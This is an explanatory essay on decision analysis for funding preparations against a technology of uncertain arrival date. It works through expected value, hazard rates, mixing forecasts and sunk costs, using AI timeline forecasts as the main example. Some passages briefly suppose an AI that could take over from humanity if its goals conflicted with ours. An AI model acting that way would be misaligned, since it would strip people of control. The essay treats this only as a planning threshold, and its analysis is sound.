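# Deciding whether to act before a risky technology arrives when its arrival date is uncertain

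## The decision and the quantities it needs

A research group asks a foundation to pay now for safety research on a technology that does not exist yet. The foundation has to decide without knowing whether the technology will arrive in three years, in thirty, or never. If it arrives in three, the research will probably not be ready. If it arrives in thirty, the research may help a great deal, or other people may have done the same work by then. If it never arrives, the money buys little besides some knowledge.

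Governments face the same problem when they consider rules or defences against a threat that has not been built yet, and so do researchers choosing what to work on for the next five years. Although the method applies to other technologies, most of the detailed work on the problem comes from people concerned with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where experts disagree about the arrival date by decades.

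The foundation is considering *early action*, meaning money or work committed before the technology arrives to make its arrival go better. It can pay for the whole project now, wait until it knows more, pay for a first stage and decide about the rest later, or invest the money and spend it in some future year on whatever then looks best. Delay has *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, but only if more will become known in time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that it will in the case of AI. He argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses remain.

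### Probabilities over dates

The foundation first needs an *arrival distribution*, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible arrival dates, including "never". Suppose it gives 20% to three years from now, 50% to thirty years, and 30% to never. Suppose also that the research has a *lead time* (the time between starting an action and its first useful result) of five years, and that it would prevent $10 million of harm if the technology arrives in thirty years. The research is worth nothing if the technology arrives in three years or never arrives. The worth of an action given a particular arrival date, or given that the technology never arrives, is its *conditional value*. The *expected value* is the sum of the conditional values, each multiplied by its probability: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × $10 million + 0.3 × 0 = $5 million. The actual benefit will be either $10 million or nothing, but the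 foundation can use the expected value to compare this grant with others.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Suppose three years pass and the technology has not arrived. That rules out the outcome that had a 20% chance, so the probabilities of the other two are divided by the remaining 80%. The chance of arrival at thirty years rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the chance that the technology never arrives rises from 30% to 37.5%.

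Published forecasts often depend on a condition that readers ignore. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A funder that takes 50% from the middle of that range still has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. If it estimates 30%, and thinks a slowdown would cut the chance of arrival before 2028 to 10% (both numbers are invented), its overall estimate for arrival before 2028 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

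"Never" disappears in much the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050". But 2050 is the midpoint of the 80%, so the plain chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%, and the date by which arrival is as likely as not falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying one group median by another is only an approximation.)

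The same figures illustrate the *hazard rate*, which is the chance that the technology arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. The 20% chance that Ord's mayor hears of the volcano beside the town erupting next year is a hazard rate. The table converts the panel's answers into rough yearly averages.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival before it | Average hazard rate per year |
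|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 100% | about 1.6% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 80% | about 2.6% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 60% | about 2.7% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 40% | about 2.0% |

Each row has the same 20% probability, but the hazard rate rises and then falls because the periods differ in length and each later 20% is a larger share of the probability that remains. A foundation that reviews its decision every year needs the figures in the last column.

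A single year is a poor summary of when a technology might arrive. Ord discusses a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Reporting only the median, about four years away, would leave out much of what a planner needs to know. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead, for example a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

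### Benefits and costs

Spending on a problem usually has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first million dollars pays for the best research teams and prevents $4 million of harm, the second prevents $2.5 million, and the third barely covers its own cost. The case for the grant depends on the effect of the next million, which depends on how much others have already spent.

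*Discounting* puts costs and benefits from different years on one scale. If the foundation can earn 3% a year on its money, $100 of benefit in thirty years is worth about $41 today, because $41 invested now would grow to $100 by then. Some people also discount later benefits simply because they are later, but that ethical position is disputed. The arrival distribution already accounts for the chance that the research comes too late, so a foundation that also raises its discount rate for that risk counts it twice.

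A *sunk cost* is a cost already paid that no present choice can recover. The *value-to-cost ratio* is expected benefit divided by expected cost, both counted from the moment of decision, so it excludes sunk costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the foundation has spent $400,000 on a pilot study, and finishing the project would cost another $600,000 for an expected benefit of $900,000. The ratio is 900/600, or 1.5. Someone who included the cost of the pilot study would get 900/1,000, or 0.9, and abandon a project worth finishing.

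Cost has an expected value too. The foundation could pay the $600,000 in two equal halves and cancel the second if the technology arrives first, which has a one-in-five chance. Its expected cost would then be $300,000 + 0.8 × $300,000 = $540,000, and the ratio would rise to about 1.7. With a limited budget, a ratio above 1 is not enough to justify a grant, because the grant also has to beat the best alternative use of the money.

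Another quantity, *leverage*, is how much good a unit of effort does if a given arrival scenario is the real one, regardless of how likely that scenario is. People often confuse it with probability, and Ord thinks this causes a fair amount of the disagreement over AI dates. Some people talk about the next few years because arrival then would matter so much, while others answer that a later date is more likely, and both can be right.

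### What counts as arrival

The foundation can't do any of these calculations until it has specified what arrives. The *arrival date* is when the technology first has the effects that the preparation addresses, which may be years after the first prototype or sale.

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast arrival date depends heavily on how arrival is defined. AI Impacts, a research group that has run many such surveys, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", meaning the point at which machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the December 2024 round, the 50% date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labor, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek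 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That is a gap of 56 years. In the 2023 round the gap was about 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The survey paper leaves the size of the gap unexplained, though it suggests that wording plays some part. A funder who takes a 50% date from a survey may therefore be relying on a number that depends partly on how the question was worded.

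Ord uses the forecast date as the deadline for having an impact, as he told Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He sets his threshold for "transformative AI" at the point of civilisational change, for example when AI could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, or when it has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He picks this point because most plans need to pay off before it, and events are likely to disrupt those that mature afterwards. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred.

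The deadline for acting may not coincide with any visible change in the economy. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that what matters for reducing AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That could fall years before AI speeds up economic growth, because winning a political struggle may take less time than building factories and rolling out products. He points out that European powers dominated the world's oceans by 1700, while world growth only picked up around 1850. He grants that such analogies are weak and that the order could be reversed. The part of his argument that holds up without the history is that two effects with different causes and different delays have no particular reason to arrive together.

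One foundation may therefore need several arrival dates. A grant for keeping automated AI research under human control has to be ready when AI can do that research, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. A grant for retraining displaced workers has a later deadline, because employers have to adopt the systems first. Ord guesses that even a very intelligent system would need between six months and twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi lists half a dozen events that people mean by AI timelines, from the first system with a given capability to everyone's death.

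### What an ordinary investment does not have

A city that builds a bridge knows roughly when it will open, and the bridge will still be useful if it opens two years late. The foundation has no such schedule for the technology's arrival, and its estimate can change sharply within months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. By 10 November he and his co-authors all thought it likely to arrive in 2027. The biggest reason was a report in which METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

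The new evidence is a reason for a funder to put more weight on the next two years, but not to rule out the 2040s. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. Zvi moved his forecast in the same direction as Kokotajlo but kept the probability for 2027 below 50%.

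A project can also lose its benefit if the technology arrives first, though the expected loss is often smaller than people fear. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. That leaves the book with 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He told Wiblin that five-year projects in general might lose 20% or even 50% of their value, which would still leave a project with ten times the impact of the alternatives well ahead of them. This calculation is only a first approximation because it assumes that a result has full value before the technology arrives and none afterward.

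Finally, the value of the grant depends on what everyone else does. If a hundred other funders enter the field in ten years, many people will be working on preparations for a late arrival, and the foundation's million will add little because of diminishing returns. If the technology arrives before then, those funders will be too late to help. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, on the EA Forum, gives this as a reason to favour near-term risks, since only people working now can act on them. Other people's later work can also make early work more valuable, as when a grant helps to start a field that others then join. Ord discussed this effect of timing in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project.

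### The order of the steps

Each step uses the results of the ones before it.

1. Describe the dates. Name the effect that the action is meant to address, then give probabilities for when it will occur, with a share for "never". If a forecast carries a condition, take account of the chance that the condition fails.
2. Value the action at each date, allowing for its lead time and for what other people will probably have done by then. Weight the results by the probabilities and add them up.
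3. Drop past costs, and count only the spending that the decision can still change.
4. Compare value-to-cost ratios at the right dates. A dollar spent on this project today competes with other projects today, and also with the same dollar, plus interest, spent in a later year when the needs and the number of other funders will have changed.
5. Choose the timing: act now, wait, go in stages or save. A foundation that starts here, with a feeling that it is "too early" or "too late", has assumed an arrival date without writing it down.

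## Computing the value of an action over all possible arrival dates

The foundation's first calculation had three possible outcomes. Real forecasts spread arrival over decades, but the arithmetic is the same however many dates there are:

expected value = sum over all dates of (probability of arrival then × value of the action if arrival is then)

The expected value of an action is EV = Σ p(t) × V(t), where p(t) is the probability that the technology arrives at date t and V(t) is the value of the action if it does. "Never" counts as one of the dates, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Hardly anyone has a separate number for every year, so in practice people group the years into windows and give each window an average value.

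Here is an example with invented numbers. A research project costs 20 units of money and takes five years.

| Arrival | Probability | Value of the project | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Years 5–15 | 35% | 100 | 35 |
| Years 15–30 | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Later or never | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | | 54 |

The expected value is 54 and the value-to-cost ratio is 54/20, or 2.7. If the foundation planned on the median date alone, it would value the project at 100, a ratio of 5, because the cumulative probability passes 50% in years 5–15 and the project is worth 100 if the technology arrives in that window. That ratio is nearly double the correct one because it ignores the 65% of cases in which the project is worth less.

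Planning on the median can also make a useful project look worthless. Suppose an emergency plan would be worth 300 if the technology arrives within five years and nothing otherwise. The plan has no value if the technology arrives at the median date, but with a 0.2 probability of arrival within five years, its expected value is 0.2 × 300 = 60, more than the research project's.

### How lead time and obsolescence set the values

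The foundation would use the same arrival-date probabilities for every project aimed at the same arrival, but the value conditional on each date depends on the project. For most early action, this value is low if the technology arrives soon, rises for later dates and then declines.

The example project is worth nothing if the technology arrives in the first five years, because it has no results to offer until then. Its value falls for later arrival dates because the work can become obsolete. Research on today's systems may not apply to the systems that eventually arrive. Ord notes in his Forethought essay that nine years before he wrote it there were no large language models, and no transformers (the network design those models use). Other people may also have done the same work by then, and a rule written for one government may have lost its supporters in the next. The last 20 units in the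 example stand for knowledge that stays useful for something else even if the technology never comes.

One way to fill in the column is to multiply the most good the finished result could do by the share that would be ready at that date and by the share that would still be relevant and not duplicated. For years 15–30 in the example, this gives 100 × 1 × 0.6 = 60. The shares are guesses, but a colleague can dispute each one separately, which is harder to do with a general feeling that the work is "too early".

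The same table shows how much a delay reduces the expected value. Suppose the 35% in years 5–15 is spread evenly, at 3.5% a year, and the project takes seven years instead of five. Then 7% of the probability moves from a case worth 100 to a case worth nothing, and the expected value drops from 54 to 47. Each year of delay reduces it by 3.5 units, so the foundation could pay a faster team up to 3.5 units more to finish a year sooner.

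The jump from zero to full value on the day the project ends is too sharp, because half-finished research may help a little, and so may a result that comes out shortly after arrival. But if the first window were worth 10 instead of 0, the expected value would only rise to 56. A conditional value is worth refining when its window has a lot of probability or when the value could be very large.

### Updating after five years without arrival

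Suppose that the foundation pays for the project, the team finishes on time, and after five years the technology has not arrived. The first window drops out, and the foundation rescales the others as before, dividing by 80%:

| Arrival | Probability at the start | Probability after 5 years | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 5–15 | 35% | 43.75% | 100 | 43.75 |
| Years 15–30 | 25% | 31.25% | 60 | 18.75 |
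| Later or never | 20% | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 80% | 100% | | 67.5 |

The value of the finished work has risen from 54 to 67.5 only because the foundation has learned that the case in which the work would have been useless did not happen. The original figure already allowed for this, since it was an average that weighted 0 at 20% and 67.5 at 80%.

The expected value of 67.5 applies only to a project that has already started. A foundation that begins the same work in year 5 still needs five years of lead time, and half of the 43.75% falls in those years if the probability is spread evenly. Its project has an expected value of about 21.9 + 18.75 + 5, or 45.6. The other foundation gained the difference of about 22 by starting early.

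### Mixing experts

Few funders know enough to estimate an arrival distribution themselves, so they rely on experts who disagree. The usual way to combine the experts' forecasts is a *mixture*, which averages their probabilities for each window of time and gives more weight to the experts the funder trusts more. In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that a reasonable choice would be to mix three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord favors mixing because a person who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people see things less clearly, when about half the time they see them more clearly.

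The probabilities in the worked example could have come from two advisers, also invented. Adviser A thinks the technology is close and gives the four windows 35%, 45%, 15% and 5%. Adviser B gives them 5%, 25%, 35% and 35%. If the foundation trusts them equally, it can average their probabilities to get 20%, 35%, 25% and 20%. Averaging their median dates of about year 8 and year 24 would instead give year 16 and discard the rest of both forecasts.

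The research project is worth 55 under A's probabilities and 53 under B's. The advisers' median dates are about fifteen years apart, but they still agree about the grant because the value lost under A's probabilities from very early arrivals is regained from arrivals in years 5–15. They would disagree about the emergency plan, which is worth 105 under A's probabilities and 15 under B's. Before spending months settling a dispute about dates, a funder can apply the formula to each side's distribution to see whether the decision changes.

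If the technology hasn't arrived after five years, the foundation should also change how much weight it gives each adviser. B gave that outcome a 95% chance and A gave it 65%, so weights that started equal become roughly 59% for B and 41% for A. Dividing by 80% in the updating table already accounts for this shift.

Setting the starting weights is harder. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by different groups, says that the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems, but that their definition of AGI is unclear. It also warns that the forecasting groups it covers earned their reputations by predicting near-term current events, a skill that may not carry over to long-range forecasts of radically new events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts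 with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

That is a reason to give superforecasters somewhat less weight on questions about the next two years. It is a weaker reason to do so for the 2040s, because someone can be right about the pace of progress over 18 months and wrong about what happens when money, chips or ideas run short. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

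### Fitting a curve to two probabilities

If an expert gives only two points, such as the dates by which arrival is 10% and 50% likely, the funder has to assume a shape for the distribution to estimate probabilities for the years in between. A common choice for waiting times is the *lognormal* curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Under this curve, the technology is as likely to arrive in less than half the median time as in more than double it.

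Ord's 2026 distribution for transformative AI is a good test of fitting a lognormal curve to two points because he published more than two. His median and 80% interval amount to a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. Since 12 is four times 3, a lognormal curve fitted to the first two points puts the 90% point at four times 12, or 48 years, compared with Ord's 100. The curve fits well at the early end, where it implies a 21% chance of arrival within five years and Ord says about one in five.

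The curve fits Ord's forecast poorly at the late end. Ord's 90% point is 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance of later arrival. The curve reaches 90% in about half that time and leaves only about 2.5% for arrival after 100 years. A funder deciding about a five-year project can ignore this difference, but one deciding about an endowment that will exist in 2100 should fit the later part separately or set aside an explicit probability for "very late or never" before fitting anything.

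There are good grounds for keeping a long tail. Ord points to leading estimates gathered in 2023 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, each of which had at least 50 years between its 10% date and its 90% date. A long tail also means that the remaining wait may not shrink as years pass. On the curve fitted to Ord's first two points, if transformative AI has not arrived after twelve years, the new median is about thirteen years away, because passing the old median without an arrival means that AI is probably on one of the slower timelines.

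When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the AI Futures Project's forecast, a member of the group said he thought it should on average. But if the new data pointed to a later arrival, the group might become less confident, because the uncertainty would spread over more years in the tail.

### The forecasts available in late 2026

The most recent detailed forecast, which Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, shows how quickly a distribution can move. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become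 only slightly earlier. By November, the whole group expected the "Superhuman AI Researcher", a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Lifland's own median for it had been about 2030, according to a statement that Zvi quotes.

METR's report, the main cause of the change, followed an 11-week investigation and covers only Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the figures behind its estimate: since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers still control the process.

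Lifland and colleagues used this and other evidence to estimate dates in several ways. They extrapolated the recent growth in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments are worth running, and got a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the speed-up they inferred from METR's report, the median was February 2027, though adding a condition about the speed-up in May moved the median later. These results are close together, but they rely on much the same evidence from one company, so they should not count as independent forecasts.

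The group's record over those three months is a reason to be cautious about any distribution produced by a model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers for November below 4% in August. A model's probabilities leave out the chance that the model is wrong, so a funder who uses them should mix in a broader distribution. The next surprise could as easily be an arrival later than the model predicts.

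The forecasting site Metaculus collects estimates from the public. In a June 2026 copy of its question list, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was 23 June 2028, from about 1,700 forecasters, with a displayed range of November 2026 to March 2032. Anthony (2020) posted a harder question there about the first "general AI system". In late 2025 its median was June 2033, with a range of October 2028 to June 2045. To qualify, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it while trying to expose it as a machine. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of this question with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Manifold's figure was 2036, but that is a mean, and a long tail of late dates makes a mean later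 than a median even when two crowds agree.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest dates, and its definition of AGI is demanding. AI must outdo the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts.

| Forecaster | What counts as arrival | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
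| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | First weakly general AI system publicly announced | Median June 2028 |
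| Anthony's Metaculus question, late 2025 | First general AI system, with a two-hour adversarial Turing test among its criteria | Median June 2033 |
| Ord in Forethought, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | More than half of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |

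The rows describe different events, so a funder should not average the last column. An automated researcher could arrive in 2027 even if a panel first agrees years later that AGI exists. The funder has to choose the row closest to the effect the project addresses, or estimate the gap between that row and the effect.

Some published dates can't go into the formula. *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the report never defines AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction a year later. The report does include its own scores for the previous year's ten predictions, with two marked right, five partly right and three wrong.

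The next table shows how much the choice of forecast matters for the example project. It keeps the invented values of 0, 100, 60 and 20 and changes only the probabilities. The row for Ord uses the curve fitted to his 10% and 50% points. The row for the panel spreads the panel's probabilities evenly between its stated dates. Lifland and colleagues did not publish figures for these windows, so the last row is an invented distribution for someone who broadly shares their view.

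| Source of the probabilities | Within 5 years | Years 5–15 | Years 15–30 | Later or never | Expected value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's forecast | 21% | 37% | 22% | 20% | 54 | 2.7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 8% | 16% | 24% | 52% | 41 | 2.0 |
| Very early arrival (invented) | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% | 24 | 1.2 |

The project covers its cost in every row, even though the first column runs from 8% to 70%. But at a ratio of 1.2, a faster project would probably be a better choice. If the foundation keeps the three later windows in their original proportions, the project stops covering its cost when the chance of arrival within five years rises above about 70%.

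### A project that needs five years

Ord worked through his own case in the Forethought essay. After he published *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, he believed for a while that it was too late to write another. He now thinks he overrated that argument. He allows five years for a book, which includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and a year or more for its ideas to spread.

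Suppose the book has value V if it comes out before the technology arrives and no value otherwise. With his one-in-five chance of the technology arriving first, the book's expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × V = 0.8V. The book is therefore still better than a project that does its good immediately if, published in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. He will regret the wasted years if the technology comes first, but the calculation already includes that case.

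The same calculation works for any lead time. A project keeps a share of its value equal to the chance that it pays off before the technology arrives. On Ord's numbers, a three-year project keeps 90% and a twelve-year project keeps 50%. On the fitted curve, a ten-year project keeps about 57%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best. His guess also accounts for AI safety work being more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects.

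The 80% estimate assumes that the book doesn't age, so it has the same value whether transformative AI arrives in six years or in sixty. It also relies on Ord's distribution, which he published months before METR's report. Someone who now gives 60% to arrival within five years should expect the book to keep 40% of its value, so it would have to be 2.5 times as good as the quick alternative to match it in expected value. Many long projects would not be that good, though a very good one could be.

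### Errors that come from single dates

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI at the level of top experts makes the danger of planning on one date easy to see. Ord split it by US presidential term. It implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term was the most likely, and a planner who prepared only for that term would have been unprepared in 65% of cases. (The numbers have since moved. Kokotajlo's group now gives at least 35% to a very similar milestone before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.)

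Preparing for the most likely date can also lead a planner to rank projects wrongly. Suppose one policy proposal is tailored to the next administration and is worth 100 if the technology arrives in that term and 10 otherwise, while another would work under any government and is worth 50 whenever the technology arrives (these values are invented). A planner who looks only at the next term prefers the tailored proposal by 100 to 50. Weighted by all four probabilities, the tailored proposal is worth 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 10 = 41.5, which is less than the general proposal's 50.

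It is also an error to reject a project because it would finish after the median arrival date, since half of the probability lies beyond the median. In the four-window example, the median is at about year 14. A hypothetical project costs 20, takes fifteen years, and is worth 120 if the technology arrives in years 15–30 and 60 if it arrives later or never. A foundation that used the median as a cut-off would reject this project, even though its expected value is 0.25 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 42, or 2.1 times its cost. Many long projects also produce something useful before they finish, which a cut-off based on the completion date ignores.

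People make the opposite mistake when they treat the years before the median as safe. In the example, the technology has a 20% chance of arriving in the first five years, and Ord's distribution gives about the same chance.

The last error is to pick whichever credible date is convenient. Ord expects this especially of government ministers. When an expert says that arrival could be next year or six presidential terms away, a minister takes that as permission to choose. In the four-window example, this would allow almost any conclusion. Someone who dislikes the project can assume arrival within five years and call it worthless, and someone who wants it can assume year 10 and call it worth 100. Both answers are wrong, even though the experts consider both dates credible. Ord's mayor makes this mistake by carrying on as if the volcano won't erupt, because the experts find that credible too.

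Zvi's test for AI plans is too strict for a single project, but makes more sense for everything a funder supports taken together. Under the test, a plan is not good if it assumes the crucial events come after 2027, or if it assumes they come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. The example project fails because it is worth nothing if the technology arrives early, yet it is still a good use of money because its expected value is 2.7 times its cost. Across all of a funder's projects, a window in which none has any value is a gap that another grant could fill. Ord's advice that governments hedge against early arrival also concerns the whole set of activities.

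## Sunk costs and the decision to start, continue or stop

Preparing for a distant technology can take decades, so a foundation that has made a grant will have to decide again, perhaps many times, whether to keep paying. Each time, it should count only the costs and benefits still to come.

In an invented example, a foundation is considering a two-stage project. Stage one costs 60, stage two costs 30, and the finished result is worth 80, but a half-finished one is worth nothing. At the outset, the ratio of value to remaining cost is 80/90, or about 0.9, so the foundation should not start. Suppose it starts anyway because someone first valued the result at 120. Once it has paid for stage one, finishing costs 30 and brings in 80, a ratio of about 2.7, so it should finish. It will lose 10 overall, compared with 60 if it stops.

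Finishing a project can be the right decision even if starting it was not. An applicant can therefore understate the total cost, get the first stage funded, and then truthfully report that finishing is worth the remaining cost. A funder's best protection is to insist on an estimate of the total cost before the first payment.

Past spending is sunk only if the foundation can't recover it. If stage one paid for computers that would now sell for 55, continuing means giving up that sale. The cost of finishing is 30 + 55 = 85, which is more than the benefit of 80, so the foundation should sell the computers and stop. It should also re-estimate the benefit. If another group has published most of the findings and the rest is worth only 25, stage two is no longer worth its cost of 30.

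### Keeping a programme alive until arrival

Some preparations, such as an emergency team or a monitoring network, have no final stage and help only if they still exist when the technology arrives. Suppose, hypothetically, that such a programme costs 4 a year, is worth 100 if it is running at arrival, and cannot be rebuilt once it lapses. This example omits discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

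If the hazard rate is always 5%, the average wait is 1/0.05 = 20 years. The expected further cost is 20 × 4 = 80, and the ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. Suppose thirty years pass without an arrival, which has about a one-in-five chance. The expected wait is still 20 years and the expected further cost is still 80, so the ratio for continuing is still 1.25. This is true even though the foundation has already spent 120, more than the programme could ever be worth, and a critic will call it a failure.

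A quicker check is to consider one year at a time. This year's payment of 4 gives a chance of a benefit of 100, and that chance is the hazard rate. The expected benefit equals the payment when the hazard rate is 4%.

The hazard rate often falls over time, because quiet years make the slower forecasts more believable. Suppose it has been falling steadily and is now 3%. This year's payment costs 4 and has an expected benefit of 100 × 0.03 = 3, and the expected benefit will be even lower in later years. The foundation should stop, whether it has spent 8 so far or 120.

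If the hazard rate is going to rise, the one-year check can give the wrong answer, because the payment also keeps the programme alive for next year:

value of continuing = 100 × h − 4 + (1 − h) × (value of having the programme next year)

Here h is this year's hazard rate. The value of having the programme next year can't be negative, since the foundation could stop then. So a rate above 4% always justifies continuing, but a lower rate justifies stopping only if the later years don't make up for this year's loss.

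Suppose the hazard rate will be 2% for five years and 10% from then on, perhaps because developers first have to build a factory. This year's payment of 4 brings an expected benefit of only 2. From the sixth year, the expected further cost is 40 and the benefit is 100, for a gain of 60. There is a 90% chance that the technology won't arrive in the first five years, so the later gain is worth about 54 today. Subtracting expected losses of about 10 over those five years makes continuing worth about 45. With these numbers, the programme would be worth continuing even if the hazard rate stayed at 2% for as many as 23 years before rising.

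The case for keeping the programme open depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can rebuild it after it closes. If the foundation could reopen it in year six for 10 or less, closing it would be better.

The forecasts in the previous section lead to opposite decisions about this programme. On the curve fitted to the early part of Ord's forecast, the hazard rate is about 1% in the first year and just under 4% in the second. It peaks at nearly 7% after about six years, then drops below 4% after about 35. The programme fails the one-year check twice at the start, yet a foundation that keeps it for 35 years can expect a ratio of about 1.3. (Ord's own late dates are more spread out than the curve's, so the time to stop would probably come sooner.) On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers, the average hazard rate never gets above 2.7% in any period this century, and the foundation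 should close the programme now. (The two forecasts are of different events.)

### Starting a project for the right to stop it

In the two-stage example, the foundation learned nothing from stage one about what the result would be worth. Funders usually do learn something from early stages, and a funder who can stop after seeing the results may be right to start a project that looks like a loss overall. Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when this is the case in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. In their model, a project goes through stages in a fixed order. Each stage costs money the funder can't recover and reduces uncertainty about the final benefit. The funder can quit at any point but receives the benefit only after completing every stage.

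The idea is easiest to see in a small example from a companion paper by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. Call the costs of the two stages K₁ and K₂ and the expected benefit R. Stage one will either raise the estimate of the benefit by an amount σ or lower it by σ, with equal chances, and after bad news stage two isn't worth paying for. A funder who has to commit to both stages at once should start only if R is greater than K₁ + K₂. A funder who can stop pays K₁ for certain, and then has a one-half chance of going on. Starting is worthwhile if

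−K₁ + ½ × (R + σ − K₂) > 0, which is the same as R + σ > 2K₁ + K₂

The project in the earlier example costs 90 and is worth 80. Suppose the foundation can do the cheaper stage first, and that this stage will move the estimate up or down by 50 (these numbers are still invented).

| Result of the first stage | Chance | New estimate of the benefit | Cost to finish | Decision | Gain from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
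| Good | 50% | 130 | 60 | Finish | 70 |
| Bad | 50% | 30 | 60 | Stop | 0 |

The average gain after stage one is 35, and stage one costs 30, so starting is worth 5. Committing to the whole project would lose 10 on average. The foundation would also expect to lose 10 if the expensive stage had to come first and taught it nothing, because it would get the useful information only after paying for everything. Roberts and Weitzman note that a funder who can choose the order should begin with the stages that reveal the most for their cost.

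Half the time, the foundation in this example pays 30 and gets nothing in return. Weitzman and colleagues argue that this money is not wasted, because the chance to stop made the project worth starting.

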